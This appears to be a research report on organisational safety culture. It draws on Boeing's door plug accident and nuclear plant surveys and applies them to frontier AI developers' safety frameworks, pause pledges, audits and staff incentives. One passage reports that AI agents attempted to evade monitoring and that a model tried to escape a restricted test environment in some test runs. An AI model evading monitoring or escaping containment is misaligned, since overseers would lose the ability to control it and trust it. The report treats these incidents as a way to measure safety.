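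The panel was still working on 5 January 2024, when a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers had removed the plug's bolts during a repair, and nobody had put them back. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It also concluded that the company's safety management system had been inadequate for the previous two years (NTSB, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*). Boeing had promised the FAA such a system in 2015. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the system had been running for only two years and was still under development when Boeing built this aircraft.

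Outside checks had failed too. The FAA had issued every 737 MAX certificate itself since 2019, so government inspectors had cleared the aircraft with the missing bolts. It audited Boeing's factories more than 50 times a year, but had no clear standards for what the audits should cover and threw away its inspection records after five years.

### Boeing since the door plug

After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new 737s a month. Unlike the earlier measures, this limit removed the reward for building faster. Boeing appointed Kelly Ortberg as chief executive in the summer of 2024. A year later the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, credited him with many safety improvements but wanted more, according to OPB (2025), Oregon's public broadcaster. By early 2026, ten of the twelve board nominees had joined since 2019, according to Quartr's *Proxy filing summary* (2026), and Boeing had written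 a new set of values.

According to Boeing's *2026 Investor Update*, one company-wide score has decided the annual bonuses of executives and much of the workforce since 2025. The effect on safety depends on what the score counts. If it mostly rewards deliveries, a mechanic who holds up an aircraft reduces colleagues' bonuses as well, and they may press the mechanic to release it. Colleagues have a reason to support the delay if the score mostly rewards work done right the first time.

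The clearest change in authority is over when an aircraft may move along the assembly line. Hector Silva, Boeing's vice president of quality, said in HeadTopics' *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027* that each team used to decide for itself, with inconsistent results. Now engineering, operations and quality staff apply the same criteria before an aircraft moves. Silva said this had helped to halve "travelled work", the tasks that workers finish away from their proper place on the line. Such work contributed to the door plug accident. The figure comes from Boeing, but it is more informative than a survey of attitudes because it measures something close to the cause of the accident.

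Regulators have become more satisfied with Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality over eight months whichever of them did the checking, and in July 2026 it returned the whole job to Boeing. Alternating weeks is a good design, because the aircraft in one week should be much like those in the next. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing results. The comparison also covers only the final check, and the FAA's own final check had not caught the missing bolts in 2023. The FAA continues to inspect Boeing's factories and assess its safety culture. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, report that a new 737 production line must still pass an FAA audit before Boeing delivers any aircraft from it.

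The production limit had risen to 47 a month by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*), but Boeing was building only about 42. In September, Ortberg said that production was not yet stable, and the shares fell by 5.3 per cent during the day (Asianet Newsable, *BA Stock Drops Over 5%*). In October he postponed the planned increase to 52 a month until the second half of 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). He blamed slow wing production, so Boeing may have been unable to build faster even if he had wanted to. If he did accept a lower share price to avoid rushing, that was an enacted priority, and staff will have noticed. In November the company announced that it would cut 5 per cent of its 50,000 commercial aircraft staff, which could add to the loss of experience that worried the expert panel.

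The order of events at Boeing counts against relying on stated values. Between 2019 and 2023 the company used training, slogans, a reporting portal and a small change to bonuses, but these measures did not reach the people who handled the door plug. The improvements followed a production limit, a new chief executive and a common rule for stopping the line. Defenders of values can fairly reply that Boeing's staff never believed in the programme. The case also does not show which of the later measures helped, because Boeing introduced them at about the same time and while building fewer aircraft. Nobody will know whether the improvements survive pressure until the company tries to build 52 aircraft a month.

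### How to test whether gains survive

To settle whether safer conduct survives pressure to deliver, researchers would have to follow workplaces with and without a safety programme through a period of such pressure. A company with many plants could introduce supervisor feedback at half of them, chosen at random, and the researchers could keep measuring injuries at all the plants when a large order arrived or the company was close to meeting a profit forecast.

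Suppose that in calm periods the plants with the programme have 4 injuries a year per 100 workers and the others have 5. Pressure to deliver then raises the rate at the other plants by 12 per cent, to 5.6. If the rate at the plants with the programme stays near 4, their commitment to safety holds under pressure. If it rises to about 4.5, the increase is also 12 per cent, so the programme still prevents injuries but gives no extra protection when work is late. If it reaches 5.6, the programme prevents injuries only in calm periods. A trial that ended during the calm period would show the same benefit in all three cases.

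Existing records could partly answer this question. A researcher could combine data from the inspection lottery that Johnson and colleagues studied with Caskey and Ozel's measure of pressure, since both studies used injury figures that employers reported to the same regulator. The combined data would show whether injuries rose less at inspected workplaces when their parent company only just met its forecasts. This would test only outside inspections, because there is no comparable public record of which companies trained their supervisors or taught values.

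Companies also cancel programmes when money is short. For a fair trial, the researchers would have to keep counting plants that cancelled the programme as part of the programme group. Otherwise the group would contain only companies that could afford to continue, and the programme would appear to withstand pressure better than it did.

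## Whether findings about workplace accidents apply to AI developers

Most of the evidence so far comes from workplaces where accidents hurt the people doing the work, and researchers can count the injuries. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has hardly any injuries to count. People worry instead that criminals will use its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that its systems will act in ways nobody intended. Readers may reasonably doubt whether the results of a trial with supervisors at a metal-processing plant apply at all to such a company.

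### What AI companies share with other employers

An engineer who must choose between finishing a safety test and launching a model on the promised date is in much the same position as the crew at the tank. The engineer also has a manager whose reactions show what matters, and perhaps a bonus that depends on the launch. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about unmeasured tasks applies equally well to a neglected air test and a neglected search for dangerous abilities in a new model.

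Industries with rare disasters are a closer comparison for AI developers than industries with frequent injuries. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from disasters in nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight and finance. They argue that people usually knew about the hazard beforehand, but that pressure or poor communication kept the organisation from acting on it. At Chernobyl, operators carried out a safety test many hours late, at night, because nearby factories needed the power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed that rising interest rates threatened the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after selling bonds at a loss. Kroll and colleagues see similar conditions in technology companies,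 including constant rushing, hostility to bad news and safety reviews that cannot block a launch.

They also describe a software practice that resembles stop-work authority. Site reliability engineers, who keep large internet services running, agree with managers in advance on how much failure is acceptable. If a company aims to keep a service working 99.9 per cent of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up that allowance, engineers can delay new features. Managers can overrule them, but the company deliberately makes this difficult. The practice shows that fast-moving software companies can accept delays. However, outages cost the company money, whereas harm to outsiders may not, and Kroll and colleagues concede that regulation may be needed to give companies a reason to prevent that harm.

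Their argument has two weaknesses. They mostly studied organisations that had disasters, but plenty of others rush work and hide bad news without having one, so we can't tell from these cases how much such conditions raise the risk. They also reject treating hypothetical future AI as a disaster in itself and concentrate on harms from systems already in use, so their comparison is least developed for the future models that most worry many people at AI companies.

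### Surveys in nuclear plants

David Robinson, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or airports, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. The worst nuclear accidents are too rare to count, so nuclear researchers have studied safety by counting smaller events, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns.

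Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites, nearly all those in operation, in the summer of 2010. Staff rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". The researchers compared each site's average score with its record in 2010 and 2011. A negative correlation in the table means sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems, and "n.s." marks results too weak to rule out chance.

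| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −.37 | −.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −.21 (n.s.) | −.36 |
| Inspection findings that inspectors traced to wider weaknesses | −.39 | −.20 (n.s.) |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −.23 (n.s.) | −.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −.27 | −.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −.36 | −.22 (n.s.) |
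| Output lost to unplanned events | −.11 (n.s.) | −.31 |
| Injuries to workers | .01 (n.s.) | −.25 (n.s.) |

Survey scores tracked how well a site ran its reactor, but in 2010 they had no relation to injuries. This fits the Texas City explosion, which happened at a refinery that rewarded low injury rates. A change that reduces falls and cuts may do little to prevent a disaster, even within one industry. But the contrast is weaker than the 2010 result suggests, because the association between scores and injuries in 2011 narrowly missed statistical significance and was about as large as several associations that reached it.

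Low scores could be a result of existing trouble rather than its cause, as with climate scores on hospital wards. Morrow and colleagues say their results cannot establish cause and that nobody knows whether they extend to other industries. Earlier evidence was weaker. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that, at one nuclear plant, a scale designed to measure safety culture did not distinguish groups that researchers expected to differ. An older review published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that evidence linking culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones.

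Nearly all staff agreed that they were personally responsible for safety, averaging 6.54 out of 7, but these answers were unrelated to most measures of performance. Answers about whether colleagues promptly reported problems were much more informative, correlating at −.41 and −.48 with complaints to the regulator. An AI company that asked its engineers whether they care about safety would probably get high scores but learn almost nothing about how safely it operates.

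### Where the comparison weakens

AI developers differ from the workplaces in these studies in several ways, each of which weakens some levers more than others.

The people whom AI systems put at risk are mostly outside the company that develops them, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that those most affected can do little to examine the systems. Having outsiders at risk weakens training, which Bisbey and colleagues found generally less effective when it aimed to protect people outside the workforce. High insurance premiums for workers' injuries seem to restrain employers under pressure, but they do not apply to harm done to outsiders. Some of the best evidence for other measures does concern outsiders. Nurse staffing laws were followed by fewer deaths among patients, and the ethics-heavy exam was linked to less misconduct towards clients. These findings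 may apply less well to AI developers, because AI engineers, unlike nurses, rarely meet the people their work might harm.

The worst AI accidents are very rare or have never happened, so companies cannot usefully base bonuses on how many occur. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance that all five avoid one for ten years is about 61 per cent. If a safety programme halved the risk, that chance would rise to 78 per cent. A decade without a disaster is the most likely result either way, so it would be very weak evidence that the programme worked. Executives offered a bonus for avoiding disaster would also receive it almost every year, however they behaved. Leaders lose some influence over safety too, because each time a developer skips a test and the launch goes well, the next test looks less necessary.

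The hazards AI developers face change with each new model, every few months. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, add that an AI system could be dangerous while the company is still training it, whereas an aircraft's safety risks begin when it flies. Changing hazards make safety courses and rules about specific dangers less effective. They also make outside inspection less reliable, because an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. Engineering controls may need rebuilding for each model. General commitment to safety and the authority to stop work should remain more useful, since people can act on both when they meet a danger that no rule mentions.

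Expert AI staff are scarce and can easily leave. Kroll and colleagues write that leading AI staff choose employers partly by how serious they seem about safety. Threats of discipline are therefore weaker than on a building site, and an engineer dismissed for carelessness may soon find work at another company, as many dismissed financial advisers did. Being able to leave easily also gives cautious experts bargaining power that apprentice carpenters lack. It is hard to say which effect is larger. If cautious staff resign, the company they leave becomes less cautious, as Gelman and Shoham found among financial advisers.

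AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do part of the work. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated and reached live computer systems during a cybersecurity test, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Agents do not earn bonuses or learn a manager's priorities over years of work, so values programmes, incentives and leadership have less effect on them. Developers train agents to behave safely, but studies of human staff do not show whether this training works. Engineering controls lose the least effectiveness, because a company can limit which systems an agent can reach, however the agent would otherwise behave. Staff programmes still matter indirectly, since people decide what access to give an agent and whether anyone watches it.

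This last difference seems the most serious, because the others have at least partial parallels in hospitals, finance or nuclear power. Together, the differences favour engineering controls, the authority to stop work and enough staff to use that authority. Outside checks also remain useful if they happen often enough. The case for tying bonuses to outcomes is much weaker for AI developers than for preventing workplace injuries.

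### What could replace injury counts

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as a tool that a company can install. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior engineer to object, but the objection changes the outcome only if the company has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. They note that experiments with an appointed "devil's advocate" found limited effects when the dissent was not authentic. Documents can also become a formality. A useful measure therefore has to record both a company's policies and what it did when safety conflicted with a launch.

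Campos and colleagues treat risk culture as one part of a larger structure that also includes a chief risk officer who does not own the risks, a board committee and independent auditors. They also propose paired thresholds. If a model passes a set score on a test of dangerous abilities, its safeguards must reach a set standard, and development stops until they do. Outsiders can check whether a developer has met these thresholds, which they could not do with a vague promise. But the indicators measure models and safeguards, and the paper offers no comparable one for culture.

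Brundage and colleagues come closer to measuring the gap between enacted and espoused priorities. They want auditors to read release checklists, decision records and logs of concerns that staff passed up to senior managers, and to interview people across the company. Auditors could then compare how managers decide in practice with what the policy requires. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing slow-changing matters such as culture once or twice a year, and estimate that an audit of this depth would cost about $1 million or more.

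The number of concerns that staff raise is an ambiguous measure of safety. More reports inside a company may mean that people trust the process, whereas in the nuclear survey more complaints to the regulator were associated with worse scores. Silence can be a worse sign than complaints. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) links severe safety problems at two American nuclear plants, Millstone and Davis-Besse, to workplaces that ignored workers or retaliated against them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies, recorded no publicly known retaliation at Anthropic between its summer and autumn reviews, but a company where nobody dared to speak could have the same record. It would be more informative for AI developers to publish the share of concerns that managers resolved, how long this took, and whether the people who raised them were still employed there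 a year later.

Delayed releases are harder to fake, because a delay costs money. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, told Fortune (2025) that the committee can request delays until the company has put safeguards in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever needed to use its powers. In October 2026 OpenAI said that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. Counting delays alone would penalise a company that prepared well and rarely needed one. The share of requested delays that managers granted would be a fairer measure, and a long run of refusals would be a clear warning.

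The closest equivalent to the air test is the share of planned safety tests that a company finishes before launch. If it planned 40 tests and completed 31, the shortfall is easy to see. But the company could avoid a shortfall next time by planning only 31, so an outsider should help set the list and should see any changes to it.

Staff surveys would be cheap, but AI companies have barely begun to use them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' published safety policies, found that only xAI's mentioned surveying employees, and gave it some credit for risk culture. In that survey, employees forecast developments in AI, but there is no question about whether a manager would accept a delay.

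Incidents involving AI agents may be the best substitute for injury counts, because they are frequent. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to evade monitoring, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a restricted test environment in 1.5 per cent of test runs. Such a rate can show improvement within weeks. But it also depends on how hard the company looks, so a bonus for a low rate would discourage staff from looking, just as a bonus for few injuries discourages them from reporting injuries. Companies could reduce that temptation by letting outsiders run a fixed set of tests.

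### How to find out whether the findings transfer

There are too few frontier developers to compare whole companies as Morrow and colleagues compared nuclear sites, so researchers would have to compare teams. If several developers together had 60 teams that prepare models for release, researchers could randomly choose 30 and give their managers the kind of feedback that Zohar and Polachek gave to supervisors. Outside assessors who did not know which managers had received it would check how many planned tests each team finished and how the team handled objections.

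The assessors could also plant known flaws in each team's test results or agent permissions, perhaps 20 over a year, and count how many the team caught before launch. Software engineers already do something similar when they deliberately break parts of a running service to see whether it recovers. Planted flaws would provide a frequent, countable outcome, which is useful because real disasters are too rare to serve as a measure. The method would work only if teams couldn't tell planted flaws from real ones.

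If teams with feedback finished more tests and caught more faults, the findings about supervisors would apply to everyday work at AI companies. If they finished more tests but caught no more faults, the feedback would have increased compliance without making the models safer. Researchers should also track incidents involving the agents each team runs. If incidents did not fall even though staff behaved more carefully, the objection about agents would be correct, and money for staff programmes would be better spent on limiting what agents can access.

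No such trial could show directly that fewer disasters would follow. The nuclear industry has the same difficulty, so it assumes that a plant with fewer shutdowns and errors is also less likely to have a meltdown. AI companies would have to make a similar assumption about planted faults and escape attempts, with much less experience to support it.

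## What AI developers have promised: training, pledges and safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers make many public promises about safety. Most appear in safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework is much more detailed than "safety first", but it is still an espoused priority. The research on codes and oaths suggests asking who makes such a promise, how precisely they word it and whether anyone outside the company checks it.

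### What a framework asks of staff

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Eleven describe how the company will prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add protection. Nine include conditions for holding back a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

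One of OpenAI's risk thresholds concerns biological weapons. A model crosses it if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model being prepared for release first goes through quick tests, and the company decides beforehand which scores would be a warning. A low score can rule the danger out. Because a high score does not prove the danger, OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. When it could not rule the danger out, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed the threshold.

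The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards. If the group asks for a stronger filter, the launch may have to wait, because OpenAI promises not to release a model above this threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For the engineer, the framework means a compulsory test, a report that others will read and possibly a missed launch date.

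OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a decision, unlike the tester at the chemical plant, who had the key to the hatch and could keep the crew out of the tank. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, although the board can reverse their decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, was the only one of the twelve with a dedicated management committee for AI risk. Google DeepMind used to name three councils that reviewed risks, but a later version of its framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so an employee could not learn from it who can stop a launch.

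A safety framework is a company's promise, whereas Dutch bankers take their oath personally. Many bankers did not feel bound even by that oath, so a promise that an employer makes on an engineer's behalf probably has less influence. The sign-off before a launch is the closest equivalent to a personal pledge. It also comes when the decision is being made, and the Dutch oath seemed to help when a customer mentioned it during the meeting. But only a few people at the top sign off. Engineers make many smaller decisions earlier, such as whether a test was thorough enough, and may never think of the framework when they do.

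### From a pledge in Seoul to state law

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Some never did. The French developer Mistral signed but still had no framework of its own in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies. Signing took little effort, and a company that broke its promise risked only criticism.

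Lawmakers have since turned much of the pledge into a legal duty. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain California's and Europe's rules to staff at AI companies and briefly describe New York's. The law firm Morrison Foerster covers the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rules | Timing | Main additions to a voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
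| EU code of practice | Companies expected to comply from August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Outside evaluators for most new models, and promises about risk culture |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published framework that the company must obey, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | More detailed frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours |
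| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in a US state |

California's strictest rules apply to developers that used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they break their own framework. The maximum fine is about 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, so one fine would matter less than the publicity around it.

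The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague promise is harder to break. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in its framework. For example, it had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and then wrote only that it "may" do so. The law did not cause these changes, which xAI made before it took effect.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also written separate documents to meet the legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published its document in May and describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The legal document covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for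 California, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A regulator therefore probably could not fine either company simply for weakening a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, which is where the pledges to pause were.

Staff may think that a document written for a regulator exists to protect top managers from blame. In the survey by Treviño and colleagues, that belief was associated with the worst results. Whether staff think this depends on how managers use the document, which readers cannot learn from the companies' publications.

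The European code is unusual because it covers risk culture directly. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promise to let staff challenge risk decisions and to provide channels for raising concerns. They also promise to keep risk teams independent and adequately resourced, and to give them incentives to estimate risk correctly, which risk officers at American banks lacked. The code therefore covers authority, staffing and rewards as well as values, which fits the evidence better than requiring only a statement of values. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show regulators in some other way that it meets the law.

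A regulator will find it hard to tell whether staff can really challenge a decision, because any company can produce a policy that invites disagreement. The experts who examined Boeing had to interview its staff to find out how little the safety programme had reached them, and the European authorities would probably have to do something similar.

### What companies promise about culture and training

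SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. The gap was widest for governance, where such a company would have scored 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent, although other industries have decades of experience with risk committees and audits.

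Three of the criteria concern culture. The first is "tone from the top", or whether leaders clearly commit themselves to managing risk. Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon scored 50 per cent, and Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10. The second is risk culture, or whether attention to risk is part of everyday work. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent, and Anthropic and xAI scored 50. The third is speaking up, where scores varied most. Anthropic and G42 scored 90 per cent, mainly for anonymous reporting channels, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75. OpenAI scored 25 per cent, and most of the others scored 10 or less.

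SaferAI graded only published documents, so a low score shows that a company wrote little about its culture, not that the culture is poor. SaferAI itself warns that a company with few public commitments may have stronger practices inside. High scores are no more reliable. xAI did better than most on all three criteria, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence in 2026 that it had a meaningful safety team, and gave it an F for governance and accountability. Although the two evaluations took place at different times and covered different evidence, the contrast resembles the finding by Guiso and colleagues that the values companies advertise are a poor guide to how they perform.

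Anthropic's score for tone from the top rested partly on the company's description of its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language in February 2026, which shows how quickly such scores can go out of date.

The companies write much less about staff training than about testing models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Anthropic requires periodic training in information security. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans, and interviews engineering teams to pick up early signs of risk. OpenAI says its security programme promotes awareness across the company. An older Anthropic plan for stronger safeguards, from October 2024, also included teaching employees about insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access steals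 or sabotages a model (Anthropic, 2026).

Most of this training teaches staff to protect the company's models from thieves and saboteurs. This is useful because a stolen model could cause harm anywhere, but it does not prepare an engineer for a conflict between a safety test and a launch date. NVIDIA's drills look the most promising of the measures described because a drill rehearses a specific task, as did the driving course that reduced accidents at Televerket. An AI company's drill could start with a worrying test result on the afternoon before a release and require the team to decide whom to call and what to delay. The company could then record how long the team took and whether it reached someone with the authority to stop the launch. It would learn more from this than Boeing did from counting completed courses.

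### The pledges to pause

The most demanding promise in the early frameworks was to stop training or releasing models if the company could not make them safe enough. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided such pledges, and that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers still gave these four the best grades for frameworks, from a B− for Anthropic to a C− for Meta. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

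Anthropic's pledge was always less firm than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI policy research institute, traces its history. The first version, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It kept Anthropic's existing safeguards but moved the stronger future ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

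Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed the quick biology tests but more powerful models existed by the time longer studies finished. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

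In its policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and develops a "highly capable" model. In the second, all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic has to match them before it continues. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI is likely to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

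Since a policy change in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions make the exception narrower than a general right to match rivals, but an outsider could easily check only the public announcement.

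The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models, which the second version did not. SaferAI found no clear justification for the company's changes. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the "critical" level and the company could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model might not count, however dangerous it was, if a rival's model already made the same attack possible. Meta published a new framework in April 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised it for undisclosed thresholds and for giving the board no power over releases.

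If companies judge a model's risk only against rival models, total risk can rise even when every company keeps its promise. Suppose five developers take turns to release models, and each allows its new model to be 5 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already on sale. After ten releases the riskiest model is 63 per cent riskier than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although every company can truthfully say that each of its releases added little. A fixed limit on risk would prevent this, but the only company to keep to one might lose customers to its rivals.

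Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to Anthropic's change, but came to view it fairly favourably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. By their account, Anthropic also defended the change by arguing that the old pledge gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The carpenters' survey supports this worry, as it found that punishment for injuries was associated with less reporting. A pledge to pause needs testers who lose nothing by reporting a bad result, preferably from outside the company.

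The argument for honesty has a limit, because Anthropic reduced the gap between its espoused and enacted priorities by promising less, much as Boeing did when it softened the wording of its safety policy. Staff who want to stop a launch now have a weaker rule to cite. Unlike Boeing's new wording, though, Anthropic's policy came with a long public explanation and new duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, as well as a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it grades itself.

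Anthropic's experience suggests that precise promises work better than vague ones. It had described the safeguards for its third safety level in detail, and it says that requirement pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. It activated the safeguards in May 2025. It had left the safeguards for the fourth level and above largely undefined, and it no longer promises to adopt those on its own. The comparison is imperfect because the later safeguards would also have cost much more. But the precise promise at least let staff know what they had to build and let outsiders see whether they had built it.

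Some companies still support pausing as an option. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other in 2026, and that the head of Google DeepMind has also supported a pause. All three wanted the main developers in several countries, including China, to stop together on terms that others could verify. This condition is sensible because a company can more easily accept a pause if its competitors stop too. However, the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide, so at present an engineer could not cite them as a reason to delay a launch.

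### Who checks

After the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic publicly reported four ways it had fallen short. One round of tests finished three days late, for example, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to rush.

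The explanation is plausible because a hurried test can miss a danger. But a company under production pressure would also want fewer tests and would give the same reason. Publishing the lapses was better than hiding them, but only someone without a stake in the launch could judge whether six months was right.

Anthropic now pays for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not judge whether the company's decisions were sound, so Anthropic could pass and still release a dangerous model. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, requests one. Anthropic lets these reviewers publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. When SaferAI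 scored twelve companies' earlier frameworks, none of the companies had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Staff can do some of the checking themselves. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones with all staff who have ordinary security clearance. An engineer who has read that the company relies on a certain safeguard can ask why it is not working, like the Chilean workers who learned from pamphlets that a safety plan existed. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the unredacted report. Anthropic reasonably restricted it because some details were too sensitive, but fewer people can now notice a gap.

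The Illinois law will require yearly audits from 2028. Until then, the main new check is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

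The commitment to hire auditors is more specific than most of the promises in the frameworks, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has met the deadline. It should change some companies more than others, since their earlier commitments to outside review varied. SaferAI scored Anthropic's at 75 per cent, OpenAI's at 50, and Google DeepMind's and Meta's at 10 each.

Most of the evidence that outside checks prevent harm comes from government inspections, where the inspectors could fine employers and did not depend on them for contracts. An auditor hired by the company has a reason to keep it happy. The White House could reduce this problem by having someone other than the company assign the auditors, or by requiring companies to publish the findings in full. Auditors also need to know what to look for. The US aviation regulator's frequent audits of Boeing's factories lacked clear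 standards and did not prevent the door plug accident. Minimum standards for the AI companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

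## What AI developers reward, staff and tolerate

To find out whether a company follows its safety framework, an auditor has to learn whom it promotes, how many people run the tests, which launches were delayed and what happened to staff who objected. Until auditors publish such findings, outsiders have to rely on news reports, company statements and accounts by former staff. Most of the evidence below concerns OpenAI, where several disputes became public in 2026, so it cannot show whether OpenAI is more or less careful than its rivals.

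### Shares, bonuses and promotion

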